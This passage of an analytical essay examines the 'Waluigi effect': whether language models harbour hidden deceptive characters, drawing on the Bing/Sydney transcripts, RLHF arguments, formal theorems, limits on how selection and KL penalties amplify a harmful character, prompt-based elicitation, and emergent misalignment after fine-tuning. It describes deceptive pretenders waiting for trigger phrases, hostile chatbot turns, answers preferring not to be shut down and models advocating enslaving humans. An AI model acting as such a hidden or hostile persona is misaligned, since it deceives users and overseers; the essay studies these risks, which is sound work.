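Bob's speech makes the secret croissant lover 90 times as likely, but it also cuts the chance that Bob is happy to eat a croissant from 99% to 10%. It rules out nearly all the Bobs who are openly happy to eat croissants and leaves a small chance of a secret lover, who says the same lines as a Bob who means them. This is a good result for an operator who only wants fewer croissants eaten, but there is more reason to worry if the operator is about to optimize Bob's behaviour against a score, because the scorer can't detect the secret lovers that remain.

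One commenter suspects that the effect is partly an illusion. On this view, OpenAI's training made it harder to get mean behaviour out of ChatGPT, so people took more notice when somebody succeeded.

### Can a conversation turn only one way?

Nardo also makes a stronger conjecture, that conversations drift towards the waluigi and then stay there. The argument runs as follows:

1. At the start, the model gives weight to both the luigi and the waluigi, so anything the waluigi might do has some chance of appearing.
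2. If the character does something that only a waluigi would do, such as declaring a love of croissants, the luigi's weight drops to almost nothing.
3. No behaviour has the reverse effect, because the waluigi is pretending to be the luigi and can do everything the luigi does.
4. So each line carries a risk of a permanent change in one direction, and a long enough conversation will end with the waluigi.

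Nardo connects the third step to the asymmetry of the KL divergence. Suppose Luigi always says A, and Waluigi says A or B with equal probability. If Luigi is speaking, each A provides only 0.69 nats of evidence that he isn't Waluigi. If Waluigi is speaking, a single B proves that he isn't Luigi, so the KL divergence in that direction is infinite.

The first three steps hold in this example, but the fourth doesn't follow. Commenters on the essay pointed out that evidence for Luigi accumulates, though slowly. If each character starts at 50%, every A doubles the odds in Luigi's favour, so the danger shrinks with each line.

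| Outputs so far, all of them A | Waluigi's probability | Chance that the next output is B | Chance of at least one B in this many outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| 1 | 33% | 17% | 25% |
| 2 | 20% | 10% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 11% | 6% | 43.8% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 49.95% |

The chance of ever seeing a B approaches 50%, not 100%, because a perfect predictor that re-weights the two characters after every output produces each text as often as a process that picks one character at the start and keeps to it. Waluigi can reveal himself only in the half of conversations where he was picked. In general, the chance that a hidden villain is ever revealed is at most his initial weight, which is 9% for the Bob who secretly loves croissants. Nardo accepted this and called the original argument sloppy.

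### What a limited memory changes

Real models are imperfect predictors, partly because they can use only a limited stretch of text, called the context window. A commenter used this limit to rescue part of the conjecture. Suppose the window holds ten outputs, and Waluigi keeps saying B once he has said it. However long the conversation has lasted, the window contains at most ten As, so Waluigi's probability never falls below 1/1025, and the next output always has at least a 1 in 2,050 chance of being B. Once a B appears, Luigi's probability falls to zero, and the later Bs keep it there. About half of conversations switch to B within the first ten outputs, and half of the rest switch within roughly another 1,400.

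Nardo developed the idea later that month in *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, which treats a model with a finite context window as a Markov chain, a system that moves at random between states with odds that depend only on its present state. Here the state is the text in the window. A brief lapse into bad behavior is enough to establish a waluigi, but establishing a luigi takes a long record of good behavior, which doesn't fit in the window.

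This argument depends heavily on how often Waluigi says B. If he says B half the time, each extra output in the window halves his minimum odds, so with a window of 30 his probability can fall to about one in a billion. But if he says B only once in 1,000 outputs, each A is almost no evidence against him. The figures below give the chance that the next output is B once the window is full of As.

| Size of window | Villain says B half the time | Villain says B once in 1,000 |
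|---|---|---|
| 10 outputs | 1 in 2,050 | 1 in 2,010 |
| 1,000 outputs | practically zero | about 1 in 3,700 |

When the model's memory is short, the two villains are about equally likely to emerge at any moment. A hundredfold increase in memory eliminates the careless one but reduces the risk from the patient one by less than half. Context windows have grown enormously since 2023, so limited memory is now a poor reason to expect careless villains to emerge in ordinary conversations, though it is still a reason to worry about patient ones in very long conversations. Nardo expected the patient ones to remain. In reply to the objection about Luigi's odds, Nardo suggested that training had already eliminated any waluigi who gives himself away half the time, and that each survivor waits for a different trigger phrase.

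The author nevertheless withdrew the word "inevitable". A model can also get stuck in states that have nothing to do with villains, such as repeating a single word forever, and a conversation stuck in one of these may never reach the waluigi. Another commenter thought that nearly all the states models get stuck in are repetitive in this way.

Another objection to the idea that a luigi never acts like a waluigi comes from fiction, which contains plenty of good people with gruff manners and some who work under cover among villains. Captain Renault in *Casablanca* seems corrupt until the last scene. Nardo replied that such double agents probably have little weight, and that they are deceptive and manipulative anyway. The reply is fair as far as safety goes, but accepting it means dropping the claim that one bad line eliminates the good character. Villains also reform, as in *Megamind* and *Despicable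 Me*. Heroes who turn out to be evil may well be more common in the training text, which would make the turn towards evil more likely than the turn back but wouldn't make it irreversible.

### The Sydney transcripts

Nardo's main evidence came from the Bing chatbot, often called Sydney. In a widely shared list of its worst conversations, including one that began with a user asking when the film *Avatar* was showing, the chatbot became rude or rebellious and, according to Nardo, never became polite again. The conjecture predicts this one-way change because a rude character can sometimes act politely, but a polite character is never rude.

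Others read the transcripts differently. One commenter found cases where the chatbot went back to apologizing and suggesting a web search, and needed coaxing to become hostile again. This commenter also noted that the user in the *Avatar* conversation never tried to steer the chatbot back to being helpful. Another commenter reported that ChatGPT tended to return to its normal manner unless the user kept working to prevent this. That second commenter also had a model write a long series of events about an AI called VAUNT. VAUNT often took over the world by force and then, about half the time, became benevolent around the thirtieth event.

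The list was also a collection of Bing's bad behaviour, so it was less likely to include conversations where the chatbot was briefly rude and then recovered. Nobody outside the companies knew how Microsoft had trained the model. Several commenters thought it had received less training from human feedback than ChatGPT, or none. If it had received none, its hostility can't be a side effect of that training. *Waluigi Effect* also mentions screenshots in which the chatbot, asked for a story about itself, wrote about a Sydney who longed to break her rules. But a story about a chatbot with rules almost requires a character who wants to break them, so the screenshots are weak evidence about what the chatbot would do when nobody asked for a story.

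The transcripts show that a model could switch character abruptly and stay hostile for some time. They are much weaker evidence that describing a good character caused the switch. The model may instead have drawn on fiction because the training text in early 2023 contained few conversations with helpful AI assistants. A commenter who held this view expected most of the problem to disappear once models were trained on enough transcripts of assistants that stayed helpful.

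### Does training on human feedback remove the pretender?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second model trained to predict how people would rate each reply. Nardo argued that RLHF cannot remove a deceptive waluigi, because he gives the approved answer about croissants whenever somebody is rating him. Nardo also suggested that RLHF may make things worse.

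Those are separate claims, and commenters mostly attacked the second. One commenter accepted that deceptive characters would earn good ratings if they appeared, but replied that characters who never appear receive no ratings and so gain nothing from them. If they do appear and behave exactly like the luigi, they get the same ratings as the luigi. To show that training makes them stronger, Nardo would need to identify a causal path by which training favours them over the luigi.

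Nardo's answer was to imagine 1,000 characters inside the model. In this scenario, training kills the ones that misbehave, and the others see this and become deceptive to survive. This describes training poorly because, as a commenter objected, training adjusts one network in small steps, and there are no separate characters to see others killed.

A weaker version of the argument doesn't require so many characters. Suppose that a model gives a third of its weight each to Luigi, Waluigi and Bowser, an openly bad character. If RLHF removes Bowser and treats the other two alike, Luigi and Waluigi rise to a half each. The formula for the KL penalty gives the same result, because it multiplies the weights of two characters who write the same replies by the same factor. Waluigi's share rises only because Bowser was removed, and his odds against Luigi stay the same. If openly bad characters begin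 with 5% of the weight, removing them makes every other character only about 5% more likely.

Pretenders who sometimes slip do worse than this. Giving each slip a low rating reduces their weight roughly in proportion to how often they slip, as one critic of the essay argued. So RLHF should select against most waluigis and favour patient ones over careless ones. I think this is the most defensible form of Nardo's argument, but it doesn't imply that the total weight of waluigis increases.

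One commenter proposed a causal path in which some part of the network produces good behaviour when an internal quantity X is positive and bad behaviour when X is negative. If X happened to be positive throughout training, training would strengthen the whole mechanism without correcting what it does when X is negative. The commenter had tested parts of this. A program trained to balance a pole on a cart, with one extra input, became incompetent when that input moved far from its usual value. Some neurons in a small version of GPT-2 that normally took only slightly negative values became positive with the right prompt. Another commenter replied that incompetence is not the opposite of competence. The program merely failed to balance the pole, whereas a waluigi would have to pursue the wrong aim skilfully.

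Nardo also cited 2022 experiments by Perez and colleagues, in which larger models and models with more RLHF more often gave answers such as preferring not to be shut down. A commenter who knew the results objected that the models were mostly giving single yes or no answers, so nothing in the experiments resembled a good character turning into its opposite after a long conversation. Many traits also changed in the direction the trainers wanted. Agreeableness and conscientiousness rose with RLHF, while Machiavellianism, psychopathy, narcissism and the stated desire for self-replication fell. RLHF may well have caused some worrying answers, but these results don't look like a general reversal of the traits it rewarded.

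### A theorem about opposed components

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) gives the best formal argument for the effect. It combines a model's components by multiplication instead of averaging. It raises each component's probability for an output to a power, which serves as the component's weight, then multiplies the results together and rescales them. One component that gives a text very low probability can therefore nearly rule it out, even if another component gives it a high probability, which would be enough to keep the text possible in an average. A weight here measures a component's influence on the product, and is not the prior weight of a character in the mixture formula.

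Lee and colleagues prove that if a developer increases the influence of a good component while keeping the overall output close to what it was, other components have to offset the increase. Suppose Luigi pushes the output towards kindness with strength 1, Waluigi pushes against it with strength 1, and a neutral component does neither. Raising Luigi's weight by 0.10 adds 0.10 to the push towards kindness. If the developer allows a change of only 0.02, Waluigi's weight has to rise by at least 0.08, and the neutral component's weight has to fall by at least 0.18 to make room for both increases.

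This needn't happen if the model has a second good component. The developer can move 0.10 of weight from that component to Luigi and keep the output the same without increasing Waluigi's weight. The theorem allows for this by subtracting the influence that other good components lose. Lee and colleagues also describe a special case in which Waluigi is the only opposed component and none of the others loses weight, and conclude that Waluigi must gain. But the weights always add up to one, so if Luigi gains and none of the others loses, Waluigi has to lose, which means the conditions for their conclusion can never all hold.

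The theorem also assumes that the output hardly changes, so Waluigi's extra influence can't make the immediate output much worse. That influence could still matter if a later prompt weakened Luigi and left Waluigi in place, but the theorem doesn't cover that case. Lee and colleagues call the analysis a theoretical baseline and say that its components need not correspond to anything identifiable inside a real model.

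In a second theorem, Lee and colleagues find that, for the same small KL budget, bringing out the opposed component and then suppressing it reduces bad outcomes more than strengthening the good component alone. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a somewhat similar practical technique, in which the training prompts ask for the unwanted trait. In one toy experiment, the training replies were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the prompts asked for capitals, the model later wrote Spanish without them, and when the prompts asked for Spanish, it later wrote English in capitals. The suggested reason is that a model learns only from what it doesn't already predict, and after a request for capitals it already predicts them. Asking for a trait did make it rarer afterwards, but the model seems to have returned to its usual behavior, which can be explained without a hidden opposite.

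### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Researchers could test Nardo's definition directly by trying to bring out the opposite trait in the same ways before and after training, and comparing how often they succeed. In 2023, one commenter asked for a blind test of this kind, with predictions registered in advance. No one seems to have published one, though several recent experiments cover parts of it.

Asking for a good character appears to produce one in ordinary use. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that models that had finished their assistant training scored lower on tests of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy when their instructions described a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. This is evidence against the crudest reading of the Waluigi effect, which predicts that good instructions would raise those scores. It is much weaker evidence about a pretender, since a pretender would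 presumably give the right answers on a personality test.

Training for a belief also moves models in the intended direction. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) trained ten models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on immediate reactions that reflected a belief. Words naming the belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the replies. All ten models moved towards the belief on parts of the test that the training hadn't covered. The shifts were between 18 and 23 percentage points in four models trained three times each. A general tendency to rebound towards the opposite should have shown up here, unless it appears only under provocation.

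*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) comes closer to testing harmful behaviour. Training a model to disagree with statements that express bad traits brought its compliance with direct harmful requests down to 5% or less. On Nardo's account, we might have expected this training to make the bad character easier to elicit. But training a model to agree with the bad statements and reject the good ones could also bring compliance down to 5%, though it reduced the model's usefulness more. So low compliance by itself is not good evidence that the model had acquired a better character.

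Other experiments show that opposite traits remain available after training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted a persona feature for "evil", a direction in the model's internal activity, from a base model at successive stages of its training. It then added each stage's direction to the activity of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct-DPO, a related model with assistant training. Directions from roughly the first two trillion tokens of training raised the model's rating for evil by 2 to 7 points, and most of those increases could have been chance. A direction taken after six trillion tokens raised it by about 20 points. Assistant training had therefore not removed the model's capacity to respond to this direction. Testing whether it had strengthened the response would require adding the same direction to the base model.

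The most dramatic reversal is in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026). Its model scored low on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy until the experimenters put one invented word in its instructions. All three scores then rose to near the top of the scale, while agreeableness and conscientiousness fell. Any test without that word would have missed the other personality, as Nardo feared would happen with a waluigi that has a trigger phrase. But the experimenters had deliberately taught the model to associate the word with bad behaviour, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary training for good behaviour creates such a trigger.

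## How much can optimization raise a harmful character's share of the output?

Suppose that a user asks a base model for advice, and that a harmful character has a prior weight w of 1 in 10,000 in that context. This figure is invented, but it lets us calculate the largest share of the output that each optimization method could give the character. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 allows at most 1%. A limit on KL divergence that looks just as strict allows about 57%, and doubling that limit allows 100%.

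These shares are ceilings. The character reaches them only if the score favours its replies over nearly everyone else's, and many scores won't.

### Sampling without selection

A model can seem to change character without any optimization. Suppose the harmful character starts with a weight of 1 in 10,000 and asks for secrecy in half of its replies, while other characters do so once in 10,000 replies. When a reply includes this request, the harmful character's weight rises to 1 in 3. But only about one reply in 6,700 includes it. In all the others, the weight falls to about 1 in 20,000, so the average over all replies is still 1 in 10,000.

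The average stays the same whatever the characters say. Let p(x) be the probability that the model writes x next, and h(x) the probability that the harmful character would write it. By Bayes' rule, the character's weight after x is w h(x) / p(x). To average this over everything the model might write, we multiply by p(x) and add up, and p(x) cancels:

Σ p(x) × w h(x) / p(x) = w Σ h(x) = w

This is why Nardo's Waluigi, who starts with a weight of 50%, can reveal himself in at most half of all conversations.

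Selection removes this balance. If a scorer gives high scores to requests for secrecy, the system can draft many replies and keep one that includes such a request. This keeps a draft in which the character's weight jumped and discards the ones in which it fell.

### Quantilizers

A quantilizer discards every reply below its cutoff and makes the remaining ones 1/q times as likely. If a fraction f of the character's replies lies above the cutoff, then

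new share = w × f / q

Since f can't be more than 1, the new share can't be more than w/q. With q = 0.01, that ceiling is 1%. If only half of the character's replies make the cut, its share is 0.5%. If 1% of them do, which is the rate for replies in general, its share stays at 0.01%. (A reply that several characters could have written counts towards each of them in proportion to the chance that they wrote it.)

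Carey proves that a quantilizer never makes any action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. Actions above the cutoff become exactly 1/q times as likely, and an action at the cutoff gets the remaining probability, which is at most 1/q times what it had before. Summing this bound over all of the character's replies gives the ceiling of w/q.

Taylor's cost bound follows in the same way. An expected cost is the sum of each action's probability times its cost. If no probability grows by more than a factor of 1/q, and no cost is negative, the sum can't either. Suppose each of the harmful character's replies does £1 million of damage and all other replies do none. Plain sampling then costs £100 per reply on average, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 costs at most £10,000. The ceiling on the character's share is the special case in which its replies cost 1 and all others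 cost 0.

MIRI notes that quantilization is also the best strategy among those that keep harm low in this sense. If another method makes some action more than 1/q times as likely, and that action happens to cause all the harm, the method breaks the bound. A designer who knows nothing about which actions are harmful therefore has to keep every action within the factor of 1/q. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score within that limit by making the highest-scoring actions 1/q times as likely and never taking the rest.

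The bound is less reassuring when actions can have hidden benefits as well as hidden costs. If one in 10,000 of a base model's replies does £1 million of unnoticed harm and another one in 10,000 does £1 million of unnoticed good, the two cancel out on average. But a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise the harmful replies to 1% and discard the beneficial ones, for an average loss of £10,000 per reply. MIRI similarly notes that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value. Carey shows that a guarantee still holds if the hidden benefit of any action is at most some known amount c, but it gets worse by up to 99c when q = 0.01. If hidden benefits and harms can both be unlimited, only plain imitation of the base distribution has any guarantee.

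The limit also applies to good characters. A brilliant biologist with a prior weight of 1 in 10,000 can write at most 1% of the output of a quantilizer with q = 0.01. Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes this trade-off, in which making the quantilizer more powerful also makes it more dangerous. No choice of q can separate the biologist from the impostor if their answers score equally well.

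### Best-of-N

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give an exact formula for best-of-N when no two replies have the same score. Let F(y) be the chance that a random draw from the base distribution scores no higher than reply y, and F⁻(y) the chance that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-N returns y if all N draws score no higher than y but at least one of them doesn't score lower, so

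probability of returning y = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N

The gap between F(y) and F⁻(y) is the base probability of y. Best-of-N raises both to the power N, and because both lie between 0 and 1, this can widen the gap by a factor of at most N. So no reply becomes more than N times as likely, and the character's share can't exceed N × w.

If the character's replies outscore all others, the system returns one whenever at least one is among the N draws. The probability of this is 1 − (1 − w)^N, which is just under 1% for N = 100, 9.5% for N = 1,000 and 63% for N = 10,000. Beirami and colleagues find that N below 1,000 already gives very good trade-offs between score and KL divergence, so developers have little reason to go much higher. With N below 1,000, a character this rare would write less than 10% of the output.

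Harsher selection can make the character rarer. Suppose that all its replies score higher than exactly 99% of replies from the prior. Best-of-N then multiplies its share of the output by about N × 0.99^(N−1). The character becomes 37 times as common as in the prior at N = 100, but 23 times rarer than in the prior at N = 1,000, because at least one of the 1,000 draws nearly always scores higher than the character's replies. A developer who tests a system at N = 1,000 and never sees the character therefore can't assume that N = 100 is safer.

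Jermyn warns that harsher selection can turn up a deceptive AI. This is true of the drafts, since with N = 100 there is a 1% chance that the harmful character wrote at least one of them. But the system returns only one draft. If the score doesn't depend on which character wrote a draft, a harmful draft has a 1 in 100 chance of being returned, so the harmful character's share of the output is still 1 in 10,000. Drawing more samples is dangerous only if the harmful character's drafts also tend to score higher than the others.

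### A penalty on KL divergence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the optimum under a KL penalty as a prior updated on evidence. The base model is the prior, the factor exp(score / β) acts like the likelihood of an observation, and the goal of training is to approximate the updated distribution.

We can apply this to characters by adding up the replies that each one writes. Let m be the average of exp(score / β) over the harmful character's replies, and m₀ the same average over everyone else's. Then

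new weight = w m / (w m + (1 − w) m₀)

The character's odds therefore rise by a factor of m / m₀. The score plays the same role here as the opening paragraph in the inheritance letter. If the character's replies all score higher than every other reply by the same fixed amount, the factor depends only on that amount divided by β.

| Lead in score, divided by β | Factor on the character's odds | New share |
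|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01% |
| 2.3 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 4.6 | 100 | 1% |
| 9.2 | 10,000 | 50% |
| 13.8 | 1,000,000 | 99% |

β alone doesn't limit the factor. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, though, the largest possible lead is 1, and the factor can't exceed exp(1 / β). With β = 0.2, this allows the character at most 1.5% of the output. Halving β to 0.1 raises that limit to 69%.

Because m is an average of exponentials, it depends mostly on the character's best replies. Suppose β is 1 and honest characters always score 5. The harmful character scores 12 in one reply out of ten and 0 in the rest, so its average score is only 1.2. But m is about 110 times m₀, and the character's share rises to 1.1%. Nearly all its replies now score 12. Comparing average scores would have wrongly suggested that training makes this character rarer.

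Korbak and colleagues show that without any penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on several if they tie. If there is only one such text, the harmful character's share of the output is the chance that it wrote that text, which can be anything from zero to 100%. The penalty keeps the model's output varied, but some of that variety comes from the harmful character.

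*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes a method that achieves nearly the same reweighting without training. It draws n replies and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(score / λ), where λ plays the role of β. As n grows, its KL divergence from the penalized optimum shrinks in proportion to 1/n. But the character still has to appear among the draws, so in a case where the penalized optimum would give it a 69% share, its share with 100 draws can't exceed 1%. The paper's guarantee gives no meaningful bound when λ is small, which is when the two methods can differ most.

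Real training doesn't reach the optimum that Korbak and colleagues describe. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) treats their result as only suggestive of what happens in practice. It reports that using an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the KL divergence reaches some threshold. If so, the total divergence is a better guide than β to how much a character's share could rise.

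### What a KL budget allows

Suppose that a policy writes as the harmful character with probability p and otherwise writes as the base model's other characters would. Its KL divergence from the base model is

p log(p / w) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) / (1 − w))

No policy can give the character a share of p with a smaller divergence than this. Setting this divergence equal to a KL budget and solving for p therefore gives the highest share the budget allows. A quantilizer whose cutoff falls exactly at the top fraction q has a divergence of log(1/q), so we can compare the two kinds of limit at the same number of nats. All the figures below are calculated using w = 1 in 10,000.

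| KL divergence | Quantilizer with the same divergence | Its ceiling | Ceiling under a KL budget alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | q = 0.37 | 0.03% | 16% |
| 2.3 nats | q = 0.1 | 0.1% | 32% |
| 4.6 nats | q = 0.01 | 1% | 57% |
| 6.9 nats | q = 0.001 | 10% | 80% |
| 9.2 nats | q = 0.0001 | 100% | 100% |

The two ceilings differ because a quantilizer limits how much more likely each reply can become, whereas KL divergence is an average over replies. At 4.6 nats, the quantilizer makes every reply it can still return 100 times as likely. The other policy makes the harmful character's replies about 5,700 times as likely, an increase of 8.7 nats each, but the character writes only 57% of the replies. The remaining 43% are replies that have become less than half as likely as before, which lowers the average slightly.

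A KL limit would have to be much tighter to give the same guarantee as the quantilizer. Keeping the character below 1% in every case would require a limit of 0.036 nats, less than a hundredth of 4.6, which would leave hardly any room to improve the output.

A real optimizer won't necessarily use its budget of nats to amplify the harmful character. If other replies score nearly as well, it can gain more by improving the honest characters' answers, and the harmful character may stay at 0.01% or disappear. The harmful character can reach 57% only if no other use of the budget is worthwhile.

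The comparison also gives some reason to prefer best-of-N. Beirami and colleagues show that its KL divergence is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, a formula that earlier work had treated as exact. For N = 100, this bound is 3.6 nats, and the character's share can't exceed 1%, whereas a KL budget of 3.6 nats would allow 47%. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) finds that best-of-N comes close to the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence in tests on safety and summarization. A developer might therefore get the hard cap while giving up little reward, but would have to draw 100 replies for each one used. Those tests didn't measure which characters were writing, and a rare character with a much higher score could behave quite differently from the ordinary replies in them.

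### Why a lasting character is cheap

The last row of the table follows from a short proof. In the mixture formula, the model's probability for a text is a sum over characters, and none of the terms is negative. The model must therefore give each text at least w times the probability that the harmful character gives it:

p(x) ≥ w h(x), so h(x) / p(x) ≤ 1/w

A policy that always writes as the character gives text x the probability h(x). Its KL divergence from the base model is the average of log(h(x) / p(x)), which is at most log(1/w). For w = 1 in 10,000, this is 9.2 nats. If other characters would often write the same texts, the divergence is smaller.

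This proof doesn't depend on the length of the text, so switching to the character takes at most 9.2 nats, whether the text is one paragraph or a whole novel. This limit averages 0.09 nats per token over 100 tokens and less than 0.001 over 10,000.

The policy's divergence from the base model almost stops growing once the character's weight is close to 1, because the base model then also expects the character to continue. By Bayes' rule, h(x) / p(x) equals the character's weight after the text x, divided by its original weight. If the opening lines raise the weight from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the divergence so far is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. At a weight of 1/2, it is about 8.5 nats.

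Shifting a model toward characters that always lie takes much less KL divergence than making characters that lie occasionally do so every time. Suppose a policy gives 100 false answers in a row and is anchored to a model in which 10% of single answers are false. If a tenth of the model's characters always lie and the rest never do, the policy can switch to the liars with a KL divergence of 2.3 nats. If instead every character lies one time in ten, independently each time, each false answer adds 2.3 nats, for a total of 230. A KL budget of 10 nats would therefore allow this policy in the first case but not in the second.

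KL divergences of that size occur in practice. Reinforcement learning in OpenAI's summarization experiments typically reached about 10 nats, more than a complete switch would require here. The KL divergence alone therefore couldn't rule out that a hidden character took over the summaries, though this doesn't mean that one did. Cohen and colleagues raise a related worry based on the imitator's uncertainty in unfamiliar situations.

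A per-token limit can also be misleading. A limit of 0.01 nats per token lets the average token become only about 1% more likely, but over 1,000 tokens it adds up to 10 nats. An optimizer that can distribute this total unevenly could make the whole switch to the harmful character in the first few sentences and then follow the base model for the rest of the reply.

### Selecting at every step

The quantilizer's ceiling of w/q holds for a single selection. According to MIRI's summary, Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. This can happen when a character persists from one selection to the next.

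If a system quantilizes each of T steps separately, each step can multiply the character's expected weight by up to 1/q, so the ceiling after T steps is w / q^T, capped at 100%. With w = 0.01% and q = 0.01, the ceiling is 1% after one step and 100% after two. Under milder selection, the ceiling still reaches 100% but takes more steps. With q = 0.9, which discards only the worst tenth of the options at each step, it takes 88.

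For example, suppose a system writes a letter of advice one sentence at a time. It ranks what the model might write next by a score that favours confident sentences, and picks at random from the top half. The harmful character writes only confident sentences, and the other characters write them half the time. Every sentence the system picks is then confident, and each one doubles the harmful character's odds.

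| Sentences so far | Ceiling | Character's share in this example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 5 | 0.32% | 0.32% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% |
| 14 | 100% | 62% |
| 20 | 100% | 99% |

An honest adviser writes a confident sentence half the time, so no single choice here looks extreme. Twenty confident sentences in a row, however, would be very rare from an honest adviser. If the system had drafted whole letters and quantilized those with q = 0.5, the character's share could not have exceeded 0.02%.

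The growth depends on the steps sharing a context. If the system quantilizes one reply in each of 20 unrelated conversations, the character starts every conversation with its original weight, and each reply has the usual ceiling of w/q. The expected number of harmful replies adds up across conversations instead of multiplying. Choosing among whole texts avoids the growth within a conversation, but it takes a lot of compute for long tasks, because the system has to complete the whole task for every draft it discards.

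### Raising the weight with a prompt

A prompt can raise a character's weight without using any of the KL budget, because the limit compares the optimized model with the reference model given the same prompt. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* proves how far this can go in principle. The theorem divides a model into a well-behaved part and an ill-behaved part, as in the mixture formula, and assumes that:

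- the ill-behaved part has some weight above zero;
- it behaves badly on average after any prompt;
- each further sentence of its writing provides, on average, at least a fixed amount of evidence that it is the author.

Under these assumptions, some prompt always exists that makes the whole model behave almost as badly as its ill-behaved part. The length of the prompt needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. If each sentence provides 2 nats of evidence, about five sentences are enough to bring a character from a weight of 1 in 10,000 to even odds. A character with a weight of 1 in 100 million is 10,000 times rarer but needs only twice as many sentences, between nine and ten.

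Selecting for good behaviour makes this only slightly harder. If the system draws N replies and returns the best-behaved one, the guaranteed length grows by log N divided by the evidence per sentence. With N = 100 and 2 nats per sentence, this adds two or three sentences. Instructions to behave well help more, because the guaranteed length grows in proportion to their length. In a conversation, the model's own decent replies also count as evidence against the character, so a hostile user has to supply more text than in a single prompt.

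The experiments accompanying the theorem used Llama models and two traits, disagreeableness and hostility to immigration. Nobody can extract a model's ill-behaved part directly, so the experiments used a version fine-tuned to show the trait as a substitute. The chat model started to behave badly after about three sentences, roughly as the fitted figures predicted. Rough estimates put log(1/w) between 18 and 30, or weights between about 1 in 66 million and 1 in 10 trillion. These figures are very indirect and apply to particular traits, so they provide little evidence of how common deceptive characters are.

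The type of limit matters a lot when a character is extremely rare. If a character's share of the output starts at 1 in 66 million, best-of-1,000 could raise it to no more than about 1 in 66,000, while a KL limit of 10 nats could allow 59%. Even if the share starts at 1 in 10 trillion, the same KL limit could allow about 36%, because the KL divergence needed to switch to a character grows only with the logarithm of its rarity.

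Training on human feedback may affect the theorem's two quantities differently, making the bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish. Fewer sentences would then be needed to bring it out from any given weight. In the same experiments, the estimated evidence per sentence was about five times larger in the chat model than in the pretrained one. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* leaves the idea as an open conjecture, and two traits in one family of models are too few to settle it.

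The theorem's guarantee is also weak for the kind of pretender that worried Nardo, a character who writes like everyone else until a rare opportunity comes along. Each sentence from such a character provides almost no evidence of who is writing, so the prompt that the theorem guarantees could be impractically long. But a prompt that describes the opportunity might bring out the bad behaviour at once, even though the character's weight had barely changed.

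## Does fine-tuning bring out characters learned in pretraining?

Prompting and selection don't change the model, so a swindler who takes over one letter has no effect on the next conversation. Fine-tuning changes the model by continuing its training on a smaller set of examples. In 2025 researchers found that fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model behave badly on subjects the examples didn't cover, an effect called emergent misalignment. The leading explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens harmful characters the model learned in pretraining. There is fairly good evidence that such characters exist and can drive a model's behaviour, but it is less clear that they account for the whole effect.

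### Insecure code and malicious answers

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The model then advocated enslaving humans and gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming.

Their test consists of open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Most later studies use a set of eight questions and have a second language model score each reply from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. A reply usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes gibberish.

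The basic control fine-tunes the same model on similar requests answered with secure code. Costa and Vicente ran this comparison on four models before testing how well the models played other characters. The average alignment scores were as follows.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93 | 94 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 93 | 96 | 68 |
| Qwen3 | 93 | 82 | 61 |
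| Qwen3.5 | 89 | 84 | 54 |

Fine-tuning on secure code did not harm the two GPT models, but it lowered Qwen3's score by 11 points, about a third of the drop caused by insecure code. So in some models, part of the damage comes from fine-tuning of any kind.

Fine-tuning on data other than code can have the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each question, it also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Fine-tuning on wrong answers in any field made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning on correct answers did not. For example, when asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad advice about cars began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme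 and counterfeiting.

Models trained on subtly wrong answers became slightly more misaligned than models trained on obviously wrong ones. The scoring may partly explain this, because Wang and colleagues counted absurd or satirical replies as incoherent, and models trained on obviously wrong answers gave more of those replies.

### Why bad advice might imply a bad character

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many personas in pretraining, some of them malicious. In their account, fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a malicious persona because that persona helps the model predict those answers, and the model then shows the persona's other behaviors too.

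The mixture formula shows why the result might be broad and not confined to cars. Suppose a model gives nearly all its weight to a careful adviser who answers 1% of questions about cars wrongly. It gives a weight of 1 in 10,000 to a saboteur who gives bad advice about everything. It gives 1 in a million to an odd character who always gives bad advice about cars but is decent otherwise. (The figures are invented.) Treating each training example as evidence about who is writing, we get:

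| Wrong answers about cars so far | Careful adviser | Saboteur | Bad about cars only |
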